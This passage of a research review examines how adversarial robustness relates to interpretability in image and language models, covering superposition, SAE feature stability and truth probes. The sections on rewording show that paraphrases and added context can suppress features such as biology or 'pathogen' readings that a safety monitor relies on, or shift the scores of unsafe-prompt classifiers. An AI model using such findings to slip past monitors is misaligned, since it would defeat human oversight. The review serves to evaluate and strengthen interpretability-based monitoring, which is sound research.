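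The gradients were most perceptually aligned at an intermediate level of robustness. A network can also become robust by responding less to the differences between cats and dogs, which makes it less informative about both. Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment without human judges. They used a diffusion model to estimate how each image would have to change to become more probable, and used LPIPS to compare that change with the gradient.

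This theory predicts that gradients will resemble the data, and only indirectly that they will resemble human perception. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier is nonzero only in the parts of an image that help predict the label. In their example, those parts are the cat or dog, because they assume that the background is unrelated to the label. If every deer in a dataset stood on grass, the best classifier's gradient could highlight the grass.

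If insensitivity off the surface is what matters, training against random noise might work about as well as training against the worst case. Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, penalised networks whose activations changed under random noise. They then mapped the pixels that most influenced each answer and scored how faithfully the maps predicted the effect of removing those pixels, with higher scores being better. In a small residual network, the maps scored 0.46 with the noise penalty, 0.42 with adversarial training and −0.22 with ordinary training. In VGG19, the scores were −0.08, −0.22 and −0.18, so adversarial training did not help. The noise penalty also made the small network much harder to attack, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of robustness. It also doesn't measure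 whether the networks represent images as people do, because it compares the maps only with the network's own behaviour.

### Predicting responses in the brain

Neuroscientists often use image networks to predict brain activity. They scan people who are looking at photographs, then fit a weighted sum of a network's activations to the response of each voxel, a small block of tissue in the scan. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) did this in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, using scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. They studied brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes, and compared 14 existing networks with adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50.

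The networks predicted the responses about equally well, but differed greatly in how easily a targeted change to the photograph could alter the prediction. With one ordinary network, a barely visible change to a picture of a face moved the predicted response of the face region well outside its expected range. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Targeted changes moved the adversarially trained networks' predictions much less than the ordinary network's.

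McNeal and Ratan Murty then made the changes large enough to have the same effect on every network's prediction. With an adversarially trained network, raising the predicted response of the face region made the picture look more like a face, and lowering it made the picture look less like one. With ordinary networks, the changes were so small that the picture looked the same.

They conclude that adversarially trained networks better capture which changes to an image the brain responds to. The evidence doesn't yet establish this, because they did not scan anyone viewing the altered pictures. They assume that a change people cannot see should barely change the brain's response, but acknowledge that nobody knows how voxels respond to such targeted noise. A brain region could respond differently to two pictures that a person cannot tell apart.

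Guo and colleagues (2022) studied how sensitive monkey neurons are to adversarial inputs, and their title suggests that adversarially trained representations "may already be as robust" as the corresponding biological ones. If so, further training for robustness could make a network less like a brain.

McNeal and Ratan Murty also found that changes designed for one network transferred better to others among adversarially trained networks than among ordinary ones. They take this as evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to a common set of sensitive directions. But the adversarially trained networks all had the same architecture, while the ordinary ones varied, so some of the agreement may come from the shared architecture.

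### Searching for images on which people and the network disagree

Adversarial training makes a network ignore some changes that people ignore. Inversion tests whether people also ignore the changes that leave the network's representation the same. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart, and Feather and colleagues (2019) applied the term to neural networks. According to Nanda and colleagues, Feather's group found that people notice changes that the later layers of ordinary networks ignore, and that earlier layers are somewhat closer to human perception. Other researchers had recovered recognisable images from later layers too.

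Nanda and colleagues trace this conflict to the search. They write its loss as

$$\frac{\lVert g(x_t) - g(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert g(x_t) \rVert_2} + \lambda\, \mathcal R(x),$$

where $g$ gives the representation, $x_t$ is the target, $x$ is the image being adjusted and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term $\mathcal R$. A plain search sets $\mathcal R$ to zero, as Engstrom and colleagues did. A human-leaning search penalises fine-grained noise, which makes the result look more like a photograph. An adversarial search rewards images that look different from the target, according to LPIPS. The table gives the share of reconstructions that LPIPS rated as closer to the target than to the starting noise.

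| Network | Plain search | Human-leaning search | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, adversarial training | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, ordinary training | 0% | 16% | 0% |

The human-leaning search can make a network seem more human-like than it is, because the extra term accounts for some of the images' natural appearance. The adversarial search can make a network seem less human-like than it is, but it is a fair way to look for counterexamples. It found images whose representations in an adversarially trained network nearly match the target's, but which look more like the starting noise than the target according to LPIPS.

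These counterexamples need checking with people. LPIPS is based on a neural network, and Nanda and colleagues used it both to create the images and to judge them, so the search may have partly exploited its flaws. They show examples that look nothing like their targets, but surveyed people only about images from the plain search. LPIPS can also be much stricter than people. In one test of plain reconstructions from the adversarially trained ResNet50 on ImageNet, workers chose the target for 99.5% and LPIPS chose it for only 54%.

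There is therefore good evidence that at least most adversarially trained networks resemble human perception on the images that a plain search finds, but the resemblance probably does not extend to every image that shares a representation with the target. Nanda and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient for alignment with human perception. A recognisable reconstruction shows that the network gives similar representations to two images that look alike to us. To conclude that it represents images as we do, we would also need to know that it rarely gives the same representation to images that look different to us.

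## Does training for robustness make a network simpler inside?

An adversarially trained image network can produce recognisable reconstructions and still be hard to break down into understandable parts. Some researchers expect adversarial training to make this easier, because they think adversarial attacks exploit superposition, the overlap between features that also makes single units hard to interpret. If they are right, training a network to resist attacks should reduce the overlap. Less overlap might, but need not, mean that the network has fewer features or uses fewer parts for a given task.

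### Small overlaps that add up

When a later layer reads one feature, it also picks up interference from overlapping features. Few of these are active on an ordinary input, and the network can learn a negative bias that removes weak readings. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this works only while the total interference is small, and that an attacker can choose inputs that make it large.

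Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.05. The target's reading rises by

$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5,$$

although no single feature contributes more than 0.005. If the later layer ignores readings below 0.3, this one gets through. If the 100 nudges had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel. The total would typically be about 0.05, which the layer would ignore. Superposition could therefore help to explain why networks tolerate heavy random noise but fail under a search.

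If each feature has its own input coordinate, the 100 nudges together have a length of 0.5. A direct change of the same length would also raise the target feature by 0.5, but it would change the property that the feature tracks. The attack through overlaps produces the same reading without changing that property. If the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.05, the overlaps matter even more, because a direct change would then raise the reading by only 0.05.

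### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. A network stores more features when each is rarely active, because the features seldom interfere with each other. They trained 30 networks and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks that represented more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

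They then reversed the experiment by adversarially training networks on the same range of data. These networks represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network.

The first experiment has a weakness: changing how often features are active also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, so it would hide the effect rather than create it. They also found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps may matter as well as the amount.

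In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because they had no way to adjust superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. They say they have no other hypothesis for it, but adversarial training might instead concentrate a network's activity in fewer directions, which would make the activations easier to compress whether or not their features overlap.

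Adversarial images also activated more SAE features than ordinary images did. At the last stage of ResNet18, the average rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack. We would expect this if attacks work by nudging many features at once, but an SAE might also respond this way to any activation unlike those it was trained on.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit overlaps, we should be able to predict them from the overlaps. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this at the last layer of a classifier, where the relevant directions are known. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$, and its score is $w_c \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation. In a toy network that computes $h = W_e x$, the most efficient change for raising the score of class $k$ above that of class $j$ is

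$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Each coordinate of the toy input is evidence for one class. The attack changes the evidence for a third class $i$ roughly in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$. If the class vectors are perpendicular, this product is zero and the attacker gains nothing by changing evidence for unrelated classes.

A search found changes that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. A close match was likely, because the toy network is linear and its gradient already points in almost the predicted direction. The result without superposition is more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular class vectors, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer.

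The same experiments suggest why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. Independently trained networks can therefore share a pattern of feature overlaps that comes from the data but still causes them to make the same errors.

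Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models, with a narrow layer before the output. In one example, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but these networks were only 59% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation was 0.16, so the overlaps between classes explained little about the attacks that succeeded.

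Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect to narrowing the layer. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

### Fewer features or more?

A network could reduce interference by rearranging its features or by dropping some of them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarially trained networks drop the fragile ones. He used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6, calling these robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, calling these non-robust. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features.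 The ordinary network kept all 100 at the two higher levels.

The match is perfect, but the design makes it likely. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active in a typical input, each with a value between 5.4 and 6. The attack can be a tenth as long as the average input, or about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack several times larger than a weak feature can overwrite it, so storing it does little to help the network. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training removes weak signals. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature as one that predicts a label until somebody attacks it, but Elimadi's task has no labels. He acknowledges that his version is an approximation. He also chose a range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently removes more features. Above that range, both kinds of network kept every feature.

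In other conditions, adversarial training has the opposite effect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the number of features in trained image classifiers with an SAE. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total SAE activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give an $F$ of 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units.

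In small networks that sorted digits or pictures of clothing into two classes, adversarial training increased $F$, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced $F$ by up to 60%. The effect also depended on capacity. The narrowest single-layer networks lost features on every digit task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers and rose by up to four times in the late ones. The late increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

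Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has capacity to spare and removes them when it does not. This could reconcile their results with the others. The toy networks have five features for every dimension, so they are short of capacity by design. The ResNet18s that Gorton and Lewis examined may also have been short of capacity, because they had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10.

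However, $F$ also rises when a network uses its existing features more evenly. In the example with four features, $F$ can more than triple without any new features, so a fourfold increase in a late layer need not mean four times as many features. Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ for comparisons rather than as a literal count. They also report patterns they cannot explain, such as some networks in which mild adversarial training increased $F$ and stronger training reduced it below its starting value.

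If Bereska and colleagues are right that adversarial training can increase the number of features in a network, then having fewer features cannot be the general reason adversarially trained networks look more interpretable. They suggest that these networks may replace shortcuts with richer features that are closer to human ones, but they did not measure interpretability.

### A robust version of GPT-2 Small

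Even if a network has fewer features, the mechanism behind a particular behaviour may be no smaller. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this in GPT-2 Small. He continued training the published model in seven ways, each time on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One version, the standard model, received ordinary training. The other six minimised

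$$\mathcal L = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal L_{clean} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{adv},$$

where $\mathcal L_{adv}$ is the loss after a ten-step attack on the vectors that encode the words. The six versions differed in the size of the attack and in $\alpha$, which was 0.2 or 0.5.

Elimadi required the models to pass two tests before he compared their internals. First, they had to remain competent at indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, and all seven scored between 99.4% and 99.6%. Second, the adversarially trained models had to do about as well against the ten-step attack as against a one-step attack, because a model that resists only weak attacks can appear robust. Four of the six passed. He chose the most robust of these, whose loss rose by 0.36 under attack, compared with 1.64 for the standard model.

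He then trained matching SAEs on the residual stream two thirds of the way through each model. The robust model's activations were slightly easier to reconstruct (mean squared error of 1.129 against 1.160), and fewer of its SAE features were active at the relevant words in the task (1,196 against 1,612). Fewer features also accounted for 90% of the estimated influence on the answer (276 against 343), but they made up a similar share of the active features in both models.

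Finally, he looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections that reproduces the behaviour. He ranked the connections by their estimated effect, kept the top $k$ at their normal values, and gave the rest the values they take when the names in the prompt are swapped. If $Y$ is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F(k) = \frac{Y_{circuit} - Y_{swapped}}{Y_{normal} - Y_{swapped}}.$$

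The table shows the smallest number of connections, among the sizes he tried, that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needs fewer connections at 70%, the two tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust model needs far fewer at 90% and 95%. Elimadi treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit. At 85%, all four adversarially trained models that passed his tests tied with the standard model, so simpler representations did not mean a smaller circuit.

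The large ratios at high faithfulness thresholds arise partly because faithfulness rises slowly there as connections are added. With 1,000 connections, the standard model's circuit reaches 87% and the robust model's reaches 91%. The standard model then needs 3,000 more connections to reach 90%. The robust model's 95% figure is more fragile, because its faithfulness reaches 97% with 2,000 connections, falls to 92% with 4,000, and recovers to 98% with 8,000. If we required the circuit to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and its advantage would be twofold instead of eightfold.

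The other three adversarially trained models that passed both tests reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 connections and 95% with 2,000. Elimadi compared them all with the same standard model, so any peculiarity of that model would affect every comparison. But he also trained a new pair on a different collection of web text, and the robust model again needed fewer connections to reach 90% (1,000 versus 4,000) and 95% (2,000 versus 8,000).

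These results come from one author and one small model, and only one task allows a fair comparison. On a second task, completing a range of years with a later year, the robust model scored 0.44 and the standard model 0.67, so a smaller circuit there might only reflect weaker ability. Elimadi also measured the circuits on a single set of 200 prompts and did not repeat the standard training to see how much circuit size varies by chance. The models match in accuracy on the main task, but faithfulness depends on the size of the logit gap, which may differ even when both models are almost always right.

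He also measured simplicity without an SAE, by how quickly the variance of the activations declines from the strongest direction to the weakest. It declined faster in the more robust models, which supports the claim that their activations are simpler. But the lower SAE error could therefore come from concentrated variance rather than less overlap.

### Training with random noise

Adversarial training uses the worst disturbance a search can find. Random disturbances during training can also simplify a network's activity, in a different way. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. As the noise increased, fewer units were active on any one image, although the loss did not explicitly reward this.

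This happens because a ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative. If a unit's input would be −0.1 without noise, it should output zero, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 often pushes the input above zero and raises the average output to 0.35. If the input would be −3 without noise, the same noise raises the average output to only 0.0004. Units whose inputs are far below zero by default therefore pass on much less noise. When a unit does switch on, its input should be well above zero so that noise cannot easily switch it off. Bricken and colleagues show that noise also favours units that specialise in different features of the data. Many units came to detect edges or small spots, as cells early in the visual system do.

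The effect also appeared in a small three-layer language model. The researchers added noise before each multilayer perceptron and later removed it. At one noise level, the share of active units fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second, and from 30% to 13% in the third, with no significant loss of performance. The approach failed in AlexNet, an older image classifier, where accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%. AlexNet's activity became sparser, but only because many units had stopped responding to any input.

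Sparse activity does not imply less superposition, since toy networks store more overlapping features when each feature is rarely active. A negative bias lets these networks filter out ordinary interference, so a network trained on random noise might tolerate overlaps well but remain vulnerable to an attacker who coordinates them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise could help produce units that respond to only one thing, but they did not test this. They also make no claim about adversarial robustness, because sparse activity can hide the gradients that an attack follows without removing the vulnerability.

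Dropout, which trains a network to withstand the loss of units, reduced the effective number of features by up to half in small networks that Bereska and colleagues trained on a logical task. The reduction was especially strong in narrow networks, and accuracy also fell. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature has to occupy several units to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, removing a single unit would reveal less about what that unit does, because other units would still carry the same features.

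### Are simpler networks harder to disturb?

The converse would be that a network built to be interpretable is also more robust. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested a version of this in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*. They added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered class selectivity, the tendency of units to respond mainly to one class. Networks with more selective units, which are easier to label, were more robust to gradient-based adversarial attacks but less robust to natural corruptions of the images, such as blur.

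*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) reports a more favourable result for networks that predict the emotions a piece of music expresses. It compares an ordinary network with one designed to rely on features that people can understand. The interpretable network was harder to fool with adversarial changes to the music, and about as robust as an adversarially trained network that took more computation to train. This is one comparison on one task, and the interpretable network may differ from the ordinary one in other ways that affect its robustness.

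## Do readable features in language models survive rewording?

The designers of the music network built it to have readable features, whereas researchers who study a language model usually look for such features after training. They train a dictionary, such as an SAE, and label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Someone who monitors a model for requests about pathogens can rely on a feature with that label only if it also responds when the same request is reworded.

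Ladner and Althoff tested how well such readings survive in five open models, using their three strengths of paraphrase. Besides SAEs, they examined transcoders, which are similar dictionaries trained to reproduce a multilayer perceptron's output from its input. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a disturbance by the Jaccard index,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

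which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If two lists of 20 share 10 features, they contain 30 different features between them, so $J$ is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average over layers.

| Model | Dictionary | One synonym | All synonyms | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
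| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2's SAE, 0.37 corresponds to about 11 shared features out of 20, and 0.13 to fewer than five.

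These figures probably overstate the damage that real paraphrases do. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the smallest and largest value of every activation coordinate across its paraphrases. They then searched the box defined by those ranges for the point that changed the top 20 most. If two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which neither paraphrase produces. With GPT-2's 768 coordinates, a box can have $2^{768}$ corners, and almost none of them have to correspond to any text.

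The same caution applies to the paper's leading example, a request about how someone could "culture a sample". Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology, and all four were gone after the disturbance. Three of the original eight remained, so $J$ was 3/13, or 0.23. The permitted rewordings were as slight as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the researchers found the point where the biological features disappeared by searching the box for a way to suppress them.

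### Three causes of a changed reading

Suppose a feature labelled "pathogen" is active on one sentence and inactive on its paraphrase. The model's activation may have hardly changed, and the dictionary may be misrepresenting it. Or the activation may have changed, and the dictionary's new features may represent it correctly. The rewording may also have changed the meaning, as when an automatic synonym swap turns "a bright student" into "a shining student", in which case the features should change.

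There is evidence for the first cause. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small changes to the input can alter the concepts a researcher reads from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) while barely changing the model's activations.

Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the instability in GPT-2 to the second cause, because 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases also flipped the model's next-token prediction. The 21% figure does not show how much of the feature change comes from the model, since the prediction stayed the same for the other 79%. A model's state can also change a great deal without changing its most likely next token. Measuring feature overlap separately for paraphrases that did and did not flip the prediction would help separate the causes.

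Other researchers have interpreted the same observation as a sign of the third cause. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses the persistence of SAE features to measure whether a paraphrase has kept the meaning of the original. This is reasonable only if the dictionary and the model it describes are both stable under harmless rewording, and the other studies give us reason to doubt that they are.

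### Certifying a dictionary

Even perfect overlap would prove nothing about the model if the dictionary were unfaithful, like the imagined SAE whose features are active on every input. Ladner and Althoff's results suggest that this problem also arises in practice. GPT-2's transcoders kept far more of their top features than its SAEs did, yet they generally matched the model's computation less closely. The comparison is rough because imitating a computation, as a transcoder does, is harder than reconstructing an input, as an SAE does.

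Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness. If $z$ is an activation and $\hat z$ is the SAE's reconstruction, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\max_j \lvert z_j - \hat z_j \rvert \le \delta$$

for every $z$ in the box. Searching for bad points gives a lower bound on this $\delta$, because each point found proves that the error can be at least that large. For an upper bound, they used a verifier, a program that calculates a range containing every output the network could produce from the box. The true value lies between the two. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the dictionaries really do become less faithful there, and the rise is not just a result of the verifier's approximations.

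The verifier also calculates the lowest and highest score each feature can have within the box. A feature is guaranteed to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest score. If $s$ of the original 20 features pass this test, the Jaccard index cannot fall below $s/(40 - s)$.

They then retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of errors possible within the box. The typical upper bound on $\delta$ fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. But the guarantee about features remained very weak. Only two or three of the top 20 were certain to stay there, so the guaranteed overlap was only 0.05 to 0.08. The overlap is also harder to interpret after retraining, because only 14 features are active on average and a list of 20 has to include some inactive ones.

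The improvement in $\delta$ depended on the size of the disturbance. In a separate test, the researchers let every coordinate vary by the same amount. When that amount was 0.1, retraining improved the median bound from 320 to 95, but when it was 0.01, retraining worsened the bound from 11 to 30. Retraining also made the SAE slightly worse at reconstructing the activations of undisturbed text.

### Features that barely make the list

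A feature can stop being active even when its score has hardly changed. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in top-k SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input. They measured how often features that were active on the original text stayed active on real paraphrases of it.

In GPT-2, rare features (active on 0.5–5% of activations) persisted after rewording 65% of the time in an SAE that kept 32 of 3,072 features, and 58.5% of the time in one that kept 128 of 12,288. Common features (active on at least half of activations) persisted 99.8% and 95.6% of the time, respectively. These higher rates are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because a feature active on nearly everything would usually stay active even if the new text were unrelated.

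When Huang and colleagues varied $k$ and the size of the dictionary separately, nearly all the decline came from $k$. On average, rare features persisted 64.5% of the time when $k$ was 32 and 49.7% when it was 128, although reconstruction improved. A larger $k$ includes weaker features whose scores are close together, so a slight shift can reorder them. Changing $k$ can also change which features count as rare, which may explain some of the decline. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. One rare feature fell from 128th place, the last that counted as active, to 155th after a paraphrase. It was still in the top 1.3% of the dictionary, but it would have seemed to vanish if only active features were examined. Ladner and Althoff's top-20 lists have the same weakness, since a fall from 20th place to 21st counts as much as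 a fall to the bottom.

Huang and colleagues retrained the SAE so that features active on a text would stay ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. In GPT-2, this raised the persistence of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5% on texts not used to choose the method. The same training gave no improvement in Gemma-2-9B. Most of the gain also seems unrelated to meaning, because active features became more likely to persist on both correct and mismatched paraphrases, and the gap between the two barely changed (0.238 to 0.248).

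### Changes that follow the context

Some changes in features are too regular to be noise. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) examined 27 SAEs from eight language models on 1,000 prompts. Mei and Ma added irrelevant context, placed the request in a different format, or made small edits to its wording and punctuation. They measured the features at the same part of the original request each time. In all 27 SAEs, added context and formatting produced larger recurring changes than small edits did.

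They picked out the features that repeatedly moved in one direction and tested them on new versions of the prompts. Those features moved in the same direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for features drawn at random from those that had changed most. A feature that moves this predictably is probably responding to something about the context or format, even though it would fail a stability test.

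Such changes can affect a monitor that relies on SAE features. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on the features to recognise unsafe prompts, then kept the classifiers fixed while they changed the prompts. The features that repeatedly changed had 11 to 17 times as much effect on the classifiers' scores as other features with similar weights. A large difference is expected, since a feature's effect on a linear score is its weight multiplied by its change. The classifiers are separate from the language model, so this result does not show whether the model itself uses the features.

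### Telling truth from falsehood in unfamiliar text

Researchers can also read a concept from activations without a dictionary, by training a probe for it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models from four families still distinguish true statements from false ones when the statements look unfamiliar. They used a linear probe, a non-linear probe (a small neural network), and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers. They altered the statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish.

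Haller and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On simple, unaltered statements, all three methods scored at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. They then fitted a line relating AUC to perplexity, which is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. All three methods got worse as the text became less familiar, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True).

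The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements because a probe trained on ordinary statements might fail on altered ones simply from having learned the wrong pattern. The decline therefore suggests that the activations themselves separate truth from falsehood less clearly. The decline in P(True) supports the same conclusion, because that method uses the model's own answers. These results are better evidence of a change in the model than a changed SAE reading would be. The third cause may still contribute, since a typing error can make a name unrecognisable and a machine translation can be wrong.

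Unfamiliarity does not explain every result. Translation reduced the non-linear probe's AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation, which reverses whether a statement is true, affected neither measure. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that the trained probe caused those failures, not the model's representation.

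The non-linear probe's slope ranged from −0.07 in Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, but P(True) became slightly more robust with size in the Llama models. The exact slopes are uncertain because the paper gives the non-linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B a slope of −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another, both on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

### Does readability predict stability?

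Readability and stability are weakly correlated. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this in an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature they examined, they gave another language model 15 texts that activate the feature, had it write ten new texts on the same theme rather than paraphrases, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. This count had a correlation of 0.24 with an automatic readability score.

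Of 1,347 highly readable features, 82 responded to half or fewer of the similar texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Most readable features were therefore fairly reliable, but a researcher could not tell from the labels which ones were. To check that the texts were similar, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 texts that had not activated a feature. People rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

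The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because features that scored badly for readability but responded reliably often looked readable on inspection. But the researchers kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled, leaving out those with too few examples and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. The second group probably includes some of the least stable features, so the dictionary as a whole may be less reliable than these figures suggest.

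One known cause of unreliable features is absorption. A mathematics feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature, and training for sparsity favors activating only one of them. Such training is meant to make features readable, but it can make their labels misleading. Tian and colleagues also found that average reliability fell as dictionaries grew.

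Building readability into a network does not make it stable either, at least in image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then uses them to predict the class. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared such models with ordinary classifiers built on the same network. They used an image generator and either added noise to its internal code or switched named concepts on and off before it generated the picture.

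On pictures of birds, the concept models changed their answers more often than the ordinary classifiers at every level of both disturbances. Only one of these differences, for pictures with five concepts switched, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On an easier set of ten classes, both kinds of model almost never changed their answers. When the researchers searched for the most harmful changes to the bird pictures, the concept models were more robust than the ordinary classifiers to changes in the generator's code but less robust to changes in the concepts.

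That last weakness may not be a fault. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as robust if it stayed the same after the concepts changed, but a bird with different wings and a different beak may belong to a different species. If a classifier's answer depends on those concepts, it should sometimes change when they do.

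## Can survival under ablation be used to find a network's parts?

Researchers usually find features first and then test whether they survive. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses survival to find the parts. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits a network's weights into many small pieces. It looks for a split in which the network needs only a few of the pieces on any given input, and those few are the ones to interpret.

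VPD splits weights instead of activations because a transcoder replaces part of the network with something of a different form, which may produce the same outputs in another way. Any combination of VPD's pieces, by contrast, is a possible set of weights for the original architecture.

### Splitting the weights

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W^l = \sum_c U_c^l\, (V_c^l)^\top + \Delta^l.$$

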